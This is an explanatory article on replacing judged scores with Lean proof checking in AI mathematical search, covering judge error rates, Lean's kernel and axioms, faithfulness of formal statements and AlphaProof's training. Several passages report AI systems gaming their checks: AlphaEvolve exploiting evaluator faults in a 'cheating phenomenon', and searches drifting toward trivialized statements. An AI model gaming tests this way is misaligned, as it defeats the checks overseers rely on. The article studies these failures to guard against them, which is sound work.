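# Using proof assistants such as Lean to replace judged scores with exact checks in AI mathematical search

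## Judged scores, exact checks and what Lean verifies

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and mechanically checking every step of the proofs. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is the most widely used proof assistant, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. An AI system that searches for new mathematics produces far more candidates than anyone can read, so it needs a score to determine which ones to keep. A person or another model can supply that score by judging each candidate, or a proof assistant can supply it by checking each one, as Lean does in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for finding formal proofs.

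The choice between judged scores and exact checks matters in practice because machines now write so much mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code, and three of those without it have since been retracted because of a sign error. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives these figures in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. He rejects two common reactions to such releases: that Lean code guarantees a paper is correct, and that it means little because Lean has had bugs and AI systems look for loopholes.

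### Searching by selection

In an evolutionary search, a language model does the work that mutation does in biology. The loop runs like this:

1. The model writes a batch of candidates, which may be proofs, mathematical objects, or short programs that build such objects.
2. An evaluator gives each candidate a score, called its fitness.
3. The system keeps the candidates with the best scores.
4. It puts some of the survivors into the model's next prompt, and the model writes altered or combined versions of them.
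5. The new versions go to the evaluator, and the loop repeats until a candidate reaches the goal or the budget runs out.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced Google DeepMind's FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch used this loop to evolve single functions of 10 or 20 lines, while its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of code. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

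When FunSearch looks for large cap sets, it uses exact fitness, meaning a score from a check that accepts a candidate if and only if the candidate meets a formally stated condition. A cap set is a set of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line (in arithmetic modulo 3). The language model rewrites only a small function that ranks the points, and a fixed program adds points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. The evaluator then tests the finished set. A valid cap set scores its size, and the system discards any program whose output is invalid. In eight dimensions, the search found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Readers can accept this result without trusting the language model, because the test covers everything the claim requires.

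Even a coded evaluator can fall short of that standard. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some of these faults came from approximation. If a problem requires a function that is positive everywhere, but the evaluator tests it only at a finite list of points, a function that dips below zero between those points passes and the search keeps it. Other faults came from cheap language models used in the evaluation, which gave unreliable answers.

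Proofs are harder to score than constructions. A short program can test whether 512 points contain a line, but no program can check the infinitely many cases of a theorem about all whole numbers one by one. The theorem needs an argument, and if the argument is in English, a person or an AI model has to read and judge it.

### What selection does to a judge's errors

Judged fitness is the score a person or a model gives a candidate after reading it. The score can be too high or too low, and these errors have very different consequences in a search.

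Here is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers. A search produces 10,000 candidate proofs, of which 10 are correct. The judge accepts all 10, and it also accepts 2% of the 9,990 wrong ones, which is about 200. It therefore accepts about 210 proofs, and under 5% of them are correct. This judge graded 98% of the candidates correctly. The trouble comes from the proportions: wrong proofs outnumber correct ones by 999 to 1, so a small fraction of them swamps the correct ones. If $c$ is the number of correct candidates, $w$ the number of wrong ones and $f$ the fraction of wrong ones that the judge accepts, the correct share of the accepted pile is

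$$\frac{c}{c + f\,w}.$$

With these values of $c$ and $w$, $f$ would have to fall to 0.1% before even half the accepted proofs were correct.

Measured values of $f$ have been higher than 2%. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs that human experts had already graded. The strictest rule passed a proof only if all three models passed it, yet the experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs it passed. Grayzel's figures imply that this rule accepted about 7% of the proofs the experts had failed, while a majority vote accepted about 16%. If $f$ is 7%, the correct share in the invented search drops to about 1.4%. Some of the models' errors were probably mild, since the pass mark was 6 out of 7 and a proof with a modest gap failed. But the models also had a reference solution,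 which is unavailable for an open problem.

Model graders made larger errors on university-level proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading AI-written proofs, and seven models also graded them. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. If the two rates cover the same proofs, the model passed at least about 70% of those the experts failed, since it failed only 9.8% of all proofs and the experts failed 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 was much closer to the experts but still raised the average score by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models have appeared since, and they may well pass a smaller share of incorrect proofs. The formula shows how low that share has to be when correct candidates are rare.

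In a real search, a larger share of the answers accepted by the judge were correct than in the invented example, but most were still wrong. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running a research agent in December 2025 on 700 problems that a public database of Paul Erdős's conjectures listed as open. The agent's own verifier, a language model reading ordinary mathematical prose, marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The remaining 63, or 31.5%, were technically correct. One reason that share is so much higher than 5% is that many of the problems were easy. Feng and colleagues conclude that these had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. On hard problems, the share would be smaller because correct answers would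 be scarcer.

Producing more candidates does not make up for a judge that passes wrong answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the simplest form of search, in which a model keeps writing answers until one passes. The answers were computer programs, and the judge was a set of unit tests, which try a program on a few sample inputs. More attempts make it likelier that some program passes, but they don't change the probability that a passing program is correct, and the accuracy of the search cannot exceed that probability. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even when they ignored the compute used. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard tasks a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

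They contrast unit tests with an "oracle verifier", their term for a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a proof checker. It may reject correct answers, for instance by running out of time, but this matters much less because the model can try again.

An evolutionary loop should make matters worse than resampling does, because it builds on earlier attempts instead of starting afresh each time. In the invented example, the next round of prompts draws on 210 survivors, about 200 of which are wrong, and the model is asked to write more proofs like them. Whatever led the judge to pass those 200 is then likely to recur in their descendants, so $f$ should rise from round to round. Persuasive but logically unsound language could spread in this way, since Gonzalez and colleagues report that some judges reward it.

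### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Lean needs no judge because it reduces proof checking to a much simpler task, comparing types. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type `ℕ`, the natural numbers, written `3 : ℕ`. A function from natural numbers to natural numbers has the type `ℕ → ℕ`, and Lean rejects an attempt to apply it to something that is not a natural number. Programmers know this kind of check from ordinary languages, where it catches attempts to add a number to a name.

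Lean extends the idea to mathematics. A statement is also a type, and the things that have this type are the statement's proofs. As Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs* explains, `t : p` then means that the expression `t`, which logicians call a term, is a proof of `p`. A true statement has a proof in its type and a false one has an empty type. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Here is a complete theorem in two lines:

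```
theorem and_flip (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement and the second is the proof. In the statement, `A` and `B` stand for arbitrary propositions, `∧` means "and", and `h` is an assumed proof that A and B both hold. The conclusion, after the last colon, is that B and A both hold.

The kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, works out the type of the second line piece by piece. Since `h` proves `A ∧ B`, the term `h.right` has type `B` and the term `h.left` has type `A`. The rule `And.intro` takes proofs of two statements and gives a proof of the two joined by "and", in that order. The whole line therefore has type `B ∧ A`, which matches the type declared in the first line, so the kernel accepts the proof. The kernel would reject `And.intro h.left h.right` because its type is `A ∧ B`, even though the two statements are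 logically equivalent.

The kernel checks longer proofs the same way. It checks that the statement is a well-formed type, that every rule in the proof receives inputs of the types it requires, and that the type of the finished term matches the statement, unfolding definitions and doing computations if necessary. The theorem's name and the comments around it do not affect the result.

People and AI systems seldom write large proofs as bare terms. They use tactics, which are commands such as "assume the hypothesis", "rewrite with this equation" or "argue by induction", and Lean runs the tactics to construct the term. A tactic may be a complicated program with mistakes in it, or even a language model's guess. This doesn't make the result less reliable, because the kernel checks the finished term, however it was produced. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*,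 Lean translates the user's input into a much simpler core language so that the trusted kernel can stay very small. The kernel is still a program and has had soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. This is one reason others have rewritten it independently in Rust and in Lean itself. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other proof assistants with a similar division of labour: Rocq (formerly Coq), whose logic is also a theory of types, and Isabelle, whose most common form uses higher-order logic.

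### Axioms, sorry and Mathlib

Every proof relies on unproved assumptions. In Lean, an axiom is a term that a user declares to have a certain type without constructing it. If the type is a statement, the declaration counts as a proof of that statement, so no proof that relies on a false axiom can be trusted. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual shows how a false axiom leads directly to a proof that 2 = 5.

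Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms, and a strict check permits only these. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has one, even when nobody can say which. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal in a quotient, the construction mathematicians use to treat such objects as the same.

A further axiom, `sorryAx`, is meant for unfinished proofs. An author can write `sorry` in place of a step not yet proved, and Lean will accept the step with a warning. This is convenient for planning a long proof, but `sorryAx` can prove any statement, and the kernel accepts it because its type always matches. A theorem can also depend on a `sorry` many files away. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems, so it shows any reliance on `sorryAx`. The Lean Language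 Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends running this command because the editor's check marks, which appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, do not reveal a `sorry` in an earlier result.

Most Lean proofs also draw on Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, along with 770 contributors and 60 reviewers. New proofs can cite the library's theorems, but its definitions matter just as much, because they determine what a formal statement about a prime number or a smooth surface means. The kernel can check proofs about a definition, but human reviewers have to judge whether the definition captures the usual notion.

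With these parts in place, exact fitness for proofs has a short definition. For a fixed formal statement $S$ and a candidate proof $P$,

$$F_S(P) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the kernel accepts } P \text{ as a proof of } S \text{ from the permitted axioms,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the invented search, all 9,990 wrong proofs now score 0. Only correct proofs are accepted, however many candidates the model produces and however rare the correct ones are. But every candidate has to be in Lean, so a correct idea that the model cannot express in Lean also scores 0. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this limit in their work on Kakeya sets, which are sets containing a line in every direction. They wanted to be certain of an AI-written proof, and in three dimensions AlphaProof could translate the argument into Lean because its steps were elementary and Mathlib already had the necessary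 material. The four-dimensional proof, which involved elliptic curves, was too difficult to translate, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

A score of 0 or 1 also gives the search little direction, because a proof with one missing step scores the same as nonsense. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score varies smoothly. Lean partly offsets this lack of direction by reporting which goals a partial proof has left open. A system can also use judged scores to choose between unfinished attempts and leave final acceptance to the kernel. The judge's mistakes then waste effort but cannot put a false proof into the results.

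### The intended claim, the formal statement and the proof

The definition of $F_S(P)$ includes a statement and a proof, but not the intended claim, which is the assertion that mathematicians have in mind and usually write in ordinary language. The formal statement is the Lean sentence meant to express that claim, and the proof is the term that the kernel checks against the formal statement. Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, but, in the words of the Lean Language Reference, "not whether it is the intended statement". A formal statement is faithful if it expresses the intended claim and misstated if it differs from the claim in meaning.

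Buzzard's Xena post gives an example of Lean code that compiles but misstates the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Two lines of Lean define `FermatsLastTheorem` as the proposition that for all `a`, `b`, `c` and `n` of type `ℕ`, if `n ≥ 3`, then `a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`. The code looks right at first glance, but the formal statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean gives no warning because a false statement is still a valid type, though an empty one.

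When a search aims only to prove the statement, this mistake wastes computing time but does no other harm. No proof can pass the kernel, so the search would keep scoring 0 until somebody eventually examined the statement and found the fault. The mistake is more serious when a search also tries to refute its targets, because the kernel would accept a one-line disproof of `FermatsLastTheorem` that is valid for the formal statement but has no bearing on Fermat's actual theorem.

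The same oversight about 0 does real damage in a claim that something exists. Take the claim that there are positive whole numbers with $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$. Euler believed that there were none, and the smallest solution has $d$ = 422,481. A hurried translation into Lean might read:

```
∃ a b c d : ℕ, a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4
```

The statement can be proved by setting all four numbers to 0. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, and the fitness is 1, but the error has trivialized the statement by making it easy to prove. A search will tend to find such proofs because they are the easiest to reach, and once a proof is accepted, nobody has a reason to recheck the statement. In a search that rewards proofs, errors that make a statement easy to prove are therefore more likely to go unnoticed than errors that make it false.

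Misreadings of a problem can account for most of a set of results. Of the 63 technically correct answers that Feng and colleagues found among the Erdős problems, only 13 addressed the problem Erdős had meant. The other 50 correctly answered a different reading, often a trivial one. These errors did not come from translation into Lean, since the agent wrote in ordinary language, but Lean's kernel would still have accepted a formal proof of any of the 50. Usually the agent had given a technical term a different meaning from the one used in the database. In some cases the written problem was itself wrong. The entry for problem 75 accurately copied one of Erdős's papers, but the formulation in the paper was wrong, so even a perfect translation into Lean would have missed the intended claim.

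Checking that a Lean statement matches an informal claim takes a reader who understands both, and the work grows with the number of definitions involved. A mathematician who knows Lean can spot the flaw in the two lines about Fermat almost at once. But a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a central open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, according to Buzzard, because Mathlib does not yet have the definitions needed to state it. Whether the Lean statement matches the informal one is the first of four questions Buzzard would ask about any Lean code before trusting it. For the Hodge conjecture, a person might have to read thousands of lines to answer that question, even without a proof to check.

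## Theory: what a checked proof guarantees and what no checker can decide

### From an accepted proof to a true claim

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof $P$ of a formal statement $S$, people usually conclude that the intended claim $I$ is true. This conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The checker is sound: if it accepts $P$, then $S$ really follows from Lean's axioms and rules.
2. The axioms are acceptable: whatever follows from them is true.
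3. $S$ implies $I$.

If any of these fails, $I$ may still be true, but the accepted proof is no longer a reason to believe it.

*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) asks how a reader could come to believe Fermat's Last Theorem from computer files containing a formal proof. A machine can answer the formal question, "Is it a theorem?", but not the informal one, "What theorem is it?", because that means comparing the formal statement with one in ordinary language. To answer the informal question, a person has to read the formal statement, the definitions behind it and any outstanding assumptions, but can skip the proof. Anthropic has since produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes 13 million lines of Lean according to *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). A reader who only wants to know what it proves can skip nearly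 all of those lines.

Rechecking a proof with several independently written kernels makes an undetected soundness bug less likely, because the same false proof would have to get past all of them. But even the strictest check in the Lean Language Reference still depends on assumptions, including that Lean's logic is sound and that no one made a mistake in stating the theorem.

For much of mathematics, the premise about axioms concerns set theory, whose standard axioms, ZFC, most mathematicians accept. Lean's logic is equiconsistent with a somewhat stronger theory, meaning that if either is free of contradiction, so is the other. That theory is ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, point out that equiconsistency is too weak a reason for trust. ZFC is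 also equiconsistent with ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", and a proof in that theory would persuade hardly anyone.

They therefore prove a closer match for every sentence of second-order arithmetic, a language for whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lean's logic proves such a sentence exactly when ZFC with the inaccessible cardinals does, so someone who accepts those cardinals can accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, provided the kernel is sound. The theorem does not extend to statements about all functions from the real numbers to the real numbers. It also relies on a model of Lean's logic by the logician Mario Carneiro, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that his original soundness proof does not directly apply to some features of Lean 4.

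### Which way the implication has to run

A proof of $S$ can settle $I$ even when $S$ is not an exact translation of $I$, as long as $S$ implies $I$. Suppose the intended claim is that there are infinitely many primes, and the formal statement is that for every $n \geq 1$ there is a prime greater than $n$ and no greater than $2n$. The formal statement is a different theorem, known as Bertrand's postulate, but it implies that there are infinitely many primes, so a proof of it settles the intended claim.

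A disproof of $S$ refutes $I$ only if the implication runs the other way, from $I$ to $S$. The two lines of Lean about Fermat's Last Theorem fail this test, because allowing 0 makes them stronger than the theorem. A weaker statement passes it. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is a sum of two primes. If a translator writes "at most four primes" instead of "two primes", an even number greater than 2 that needed more than four primes would still refute the conjecture, but a proof of the translated statement would leave the conjecture open. A search that tries both to prove and to refute its targets therefore needs both implications, which hold when the formal statement is faithful.

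Even when all three premises hold, they establish only the claim, and the natural-language proof published with it may still be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The argument wrongly factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals $-1$ at $x = 0$, where the polynomial equals $1$. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so Lean confirmed the theorem without exposing the error in the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences, though not necessarily errors, between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version.

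### How a search selects misstated statements

The third premise is especially at risk in a search, because trivialized statements, like the one that four zeros solved, are the easiest to prove. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give an example from analysis. They start from the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum, and they write it in Lean in three ways:

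- The faithful version states that a nonempty compact set has a point $x$ such that $f(y) \leq f(x)$ for every $y$ in the set.
- Another version omits the word "nonempty", which makes it false, since the empty set has no such point.
- A third version swaps the quantifiers: for every $y$ in the set there is an $x$ in the set with $f(y) \leq f(x)$. This is trivially true, because $x$ can be $y$ itself.

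The trivialized version has a one-line proof, while the faithful one takes real work.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. A project has 100 research problems stated in Lean, of which 90 are faithful and 10 are trivialized. Its prover solves 2% of the faithful statements and 50% of the trivialized ones. On average, it proves 1.8 faithful statements and 5 trivialized ones, so about 74% of the statements it proves are misstated, compared with 10% of the original set, even though every proof is valid.

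If $m$ is the trivialized share of the statements, and $q_t$ and $q_f$ are the fractions of trivialized and faithful statements that the prover solves, the misstated share of its results is

$$\frac{m\,q_t}{m\,q_t + (1-m)\,q_f}.$$

The selection effect comes from the gap between $q_t$ and $q_f$. If the prover solved half of each kind, 10% of its results would be misstated, the same share as at the start. The effect should therefore be small on textbook exercises and large on famous open problems. Careful translation reduces the share of misstated results but may not eliminate them. With one trivialized statement in 100 instead of ten, about 20% of the results would still be misstated. A stronger prover also helps if the problems stay the same. If it solved 20% of the faithful statements, the misstated share would fall from 74% to about 22%.

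These errors are easier to contain than a judge's errors. When a judge scores fitness, every new candidate is another chance for a wrong proof to pass. A fixed list of statements contains a fixed number of bad ones, and a person needs to read only the few that the prover solves. This advantage disappears if the system can rewrite a statement whenever a proof attempt fails. Each rewrite is another chance to produce a trivial version, and the loop stops as soon as Lean accepts a proof of one. Bastounis and colleagues argue that current autoformalization systems work much like this.

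### Ambiguity and the arithmetical hierarchy

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, and that some ambiguities are much harder to resolve than others, as measured against two standard ideas from the theory of computation.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a program stops, running it will eventually confirm that, but a program that is still running might stop later, no matter how long it has already run.

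The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions about whole numbers by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of a condition that a program can check. "There is a step at which this program stops" is on the first level. "There is an input for which, at every step, the program is still running" is on the second level, because "there is" comes before "at every". There are infinitely many levels, and each contains questions that no program could always answer, even with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question on the level below.

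The ambiguity in Bastounis and colleagues' main example comes from a hidden assumption. A textbook author picks a polynomial $p$ with whole-number coefficients from a list. The author defines $n$ as the least natural number for which $p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$ has no solution in natural numbers, sets $r = 1/(n+1)$, and remarks that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$. The algebra is elementary, but the author assumes that such an $n$ exists. If the equation has a solution for every $n$, then $r$ is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues hold that no faithful translation exists in that case and that a translator should decline to give one.

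The argument then goes as follows:

1. To decide whether to translate, the translator has to know whether there is an $n$ such that for every choice of $x_1, \dots, x_k$ the polynomial is not zero. This question has the form of the second level.
2. Polynomial equations can imitate computer programs. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method to decide whether such equations have whole-number solutions, showed that for any program there is a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. Nine unknowns are enough.
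3. Some polynomials on the author's list therefore have no solution at $n$ exactly when a certain program runs forever on input $n$. For these polynomials, the author's $n$ exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.
4. A translator that was always right could thus determine, for every program, whether it ever fails to stop. This is one of the hardest questions on the second level, and no program can always answer it, even with an oracle for the halting problem.
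5. Adding more alternating quantifiers to the definition of $n$ produces an equally simple remark about $r$ with a hidden question on any higher level.

Together these passages reach arbitrarily high in the hierarchy. Bastounis and colleagues summarize the result by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem that algorithms can solve through a finite number of successive limits.

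### How far the result reaches

The theorem is about a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a statement that none exists, and is right about every passage in an infinite family. A translator that is allowed to answer "I don't know" can avoid mistakes by declining the difficult passages. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, but add that such a translator would also decline some passages that have a faithful translation.

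The assumption that the translator must know whether $n$ exists is more debatable, because the translator could include the existence claim in the formal statement: "there is a least $n$ with this property, and for that $n$ the identity holds." Bertrand Russell analysed phrases of the form "the such-and-such" this way in 1905. The translator could write such a statement for every polynomial on the list without knowing whether it is true. The prover would then have to establish that $n$ exists, and failure there is safer because a sound kernel will not accept a proof if no such $n$ exists.

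We also cannot infer much about typical cases from worst-case results. No program can decide, for every formal statement, whether it has a proof. AI systems can still prove theorems, because most statements that interest mathematicians are not built to encode the halting problem.

An expert can often judge the faithfulness of a short statement in minutes. Bresolin and Mamino write the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as

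$$\forall a\ \exists b\ \forall c\ \forall d:\quad (c+2)(d+2) \neq a+b \ \text{ and }\ (c+2)(d+2) \neq a+b+2,$$

where all the variables are natural numbers, including 0. Since $c+2$ and $d+2$ can be any two numbers from 2 upwards, the formula states that beyond every $a$ there are two numbers, 2 apart, that do not factor. There seems to be a flaw: 0 and 1 do not factor in this way either, so the formula treats them as primes. But the statement has to hold for every $a$, and once $a$ is 2 or more, both numbers must be real primes. The formula is therefore faithful, and checking this takes no oracle.

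Expert reading can still fail on small details of the library. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of the polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - n$. Setting $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ makes it zero for every $n$, so the author's $n$ does not exist. Their Lean version defines $n$ with `sInf`, a Mathlib operation that returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. In Lean, $n$ is therefore 0 and $r$ is 1, and the kernel accepts the identity. A reader who doesn't know about the default value may well miss the problem.

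### Proving that two formal statements agree

A machine can compare two formal statements, but it cannot compare a formal statement with an informal claim. If a person has written a trusted formal version $R$ of the claim, a prover can try to show that $S$ and $R$ imply each other. If it succeeds and $R$ is faithful, a proof of $S$ settles the claim. The comparison helps little if $R$ is misstated. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SemantEq* that a candidate that repeats a mistake in the reference still passes their test. Agreement between two AI translations is also weak evidence, because both models may have mistranslated the claim in the same way.

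Even with a trusted reference, provable equivalence is a poor test of translation. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, note that Lean can now prove that $1 + 1 = 2$ is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. Both are theorems, so each direction of the equivalence can be proved by proving the conclusion directly, without using the assumption. This works for any two statements that have proofs, so a stronger prover lets more unrelated pairs pass.

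This weakness cannot make a false claim look proved. If the kernel accepts proofs of $S$ and of "$S$ implies $R$", the two together prove $R$. But grading translators by equivalence is a problem, because a model could earn full marks for translating Fermat's Last Theorem as $1 + 1 = 2$.

Li and colleagues therefore allow only four kinds of step for turning one statement into another: rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or equivalence from the library, changing variables, and certain simple changes such as dropping one half of "A and B". A chain of these steps must lead from each statement to the other. A program examines the proof term that Lean checks, because a proof may mention the other statement without relying on it.

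Yu and colleagues compare statements part by part, requiring equivalent premises and equivalent conclusions. This excludes the pair of $1 + 1 = 2$ and Fermat's Last Theorem, but unrelated statements can still match. "If $x > 0$, then 5 is prime" and "if $x > 0$, then $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational" meet their definition, because the premises are identical and both conclusions are provable. The definition also rejects some legitimate rewordings. For example, "if P, then Q" does not generally match "if not Q, then not P".

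### Certifying a statement without a reference

For a new conjecture there is usually no trusted formal version to compare against. Mohammad and Sheikh propose a way to do without one. They start from the set of formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing the claim, with a probability for each. A candidate $S$ is $\varepsilon$-faithful if

$$\Pr_{J}\big[\text{Lean with Mathlib can prove } S \leftrightarrow J\big] \geq 1 - \varepsilon,$$

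where $J$ is a statement drawn at random from that set.

Nobody can list the whole set, so the method tests $S$ indirectly. From the informal claim, a language model writes related statements, called probes, and predicts how each should relate logically to the claim. For the theorem about maxima, a probe might be that the function is bounded above, which should follow from the theorem. Another model translates the probes into Lean, and automatic tactics try to prove implications between $S$ and each probe. Results that contradict the predictions count against $S$.

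Mohammad and Sheikh prove that if each probe exposes a given misstatement with probability at least $\alpha$, then

$$k \geq \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

probes expose it with probability at least $1 - \delta$. A second theorem extends this to an autoformalizer's whole output, if every wrong statement it can produce has some minimum chance of exposure per probe. Both results assume that revealing probes turn up often enough and that the model's predictions about them are correct. The first also assumes that the prover finds every proof it needs.

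Real provers miss some proofs. Mohammad and Sheikh put the miss rate at about 7% with a 30-second limit, and each probe adds that much to the bound on the chance of failure. The misstatements hardest to expose involve a change of type, such as replacing real numbers with whole numbers, and for these $\alpha$ is about 0.31. The formula then gives 15 probes for 99% detection. But 15 probes at about 7% each add about 1.05 to the bound. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that many probes.

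A perfect prover could not distinguish the faithful version of the theorem about maxima from the trivialized one. Both are provable, so they are provably equivalent, and every probe that follows from one follows from the other. By the definition above, the trivialized version is therefore perfectly faithful. In practice, the method can tell them apart only when the prover is too weak to prove a probe without using $S$. The definition is more useful for open problems, because a prover could show that a trivialized statement implies an open conjecture only by proving the conjecture itself.

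The probes miss some misstatements even with ordinary provers. Mohammad and Sheikh call these "convention drift" and give an example from algebra. The original claim is that a group homomorphism, a map that respects the group operation, sends different elements to different places if it sends only the identity to the identity. The candidate statement replaced the group with a monoid, in which elements need not have inverses. All the probes gave the predicted results, and the method classified the statement as faithful.

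But the difference is more than a convention, because the claim is false for maps that start from a monoid. One counterexample maps the natural numbers under addition to the set {0, 1}, where the operation is to take the larger number. It sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1, so only 0 goes to 0, but 1 and 2 go to the same place. A separate test that compares the types in the statement with the expected ones did flag the monoid. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend their method for deciding which statements experts should read first, but warn against replacing expert review with it.

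## A training experiment: AlphaProof and 80 million machine-translated statements

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on about 80 million formal statements that an AI model had translated from ordinary language. Experts cannot review that many, and a good number were probably mistranslated. They were still usable because the training rewarded AlphaProof for proving or disproving each formal statement as written, whether or not it matched the original.

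*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof and its results. Development of the version that attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) ended in July of that year, so the work is old by the field's standards. A later agent now uses AlphaProof as a tool.

AlphaProof uses reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to increase them. It follows the design of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, but its environment is Lean instead of a board game. Only attempts that end in a verified proof or disproof are added to the training data, so Lean's check serves as an exact fitness score.

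### States, tactics and rewards

Each attempt starts from one formal statement. At every step the agent receives the proof state, which lists in text the available hypotheses and the goals still to prove. It responds with a tactic, also as text. Lean runs the tactic and, if the tactic works, produces a new proof state. The attempt ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

Every tactic earns a reward of −1. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof, so a state that needs five more tactics has a return of −5, and the agent does best by finding short proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, only the longest branch counts. When a tactic turns state $s$ into subgoals $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the return is

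$$G(s) = -1 + \min_i G(s_i),$$

and a tactic that finishes its goal has a return of −1.

Here is a short proof state:

```
A B C : Prop
ha : A
hb : B
hbc : B → C
⊢ A ∧ C
```

The hypotheses are that A holds, that B holds, and that B implies C. The goal, after the symbol `⊢`, is to prove A and C. One proof uses four tactics:

- `constructor` splits the goal into A and C.
- `exact ha` proves A from the hypothesis `ha`.
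- `apply hbc` reduces C to B, because B implies C.
- `exact hb` proves B.

The branch for A takes one tactic and has a return of −1, while the branch for C takes two and has a return of −2. The minimum is −2, and the split subtracts another point, so the starting state has a return of −3. Adding the branches' returns instead of taking the minimum would have given −4.

Hubert and colleagues chose the minimum because it favours splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty. If a split leaves ten tactics of work, a sum gives −10 however the work is divided. The minimum gives −9 for a split into nine and one, but −5 for five and five.

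The rule counts tactics, not characters, so in the example the single tactic `exact ⟨ha, hbc hb⟩` proves the whole goal for a return of −1. AlphaProof's proofs often do a lot with each tactic. Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad asks for a proof that $(a + 2b + 3c + 4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1$ whenever $a \geq b \geq c \geq d > 0$ and the four numbers add up to 1. The proof that Hubert and colleagues print has two tactics. One cites a weighted version of the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. The other is `nlinarith`, which searches for a proof by multiplying and adding inequalities it already has.

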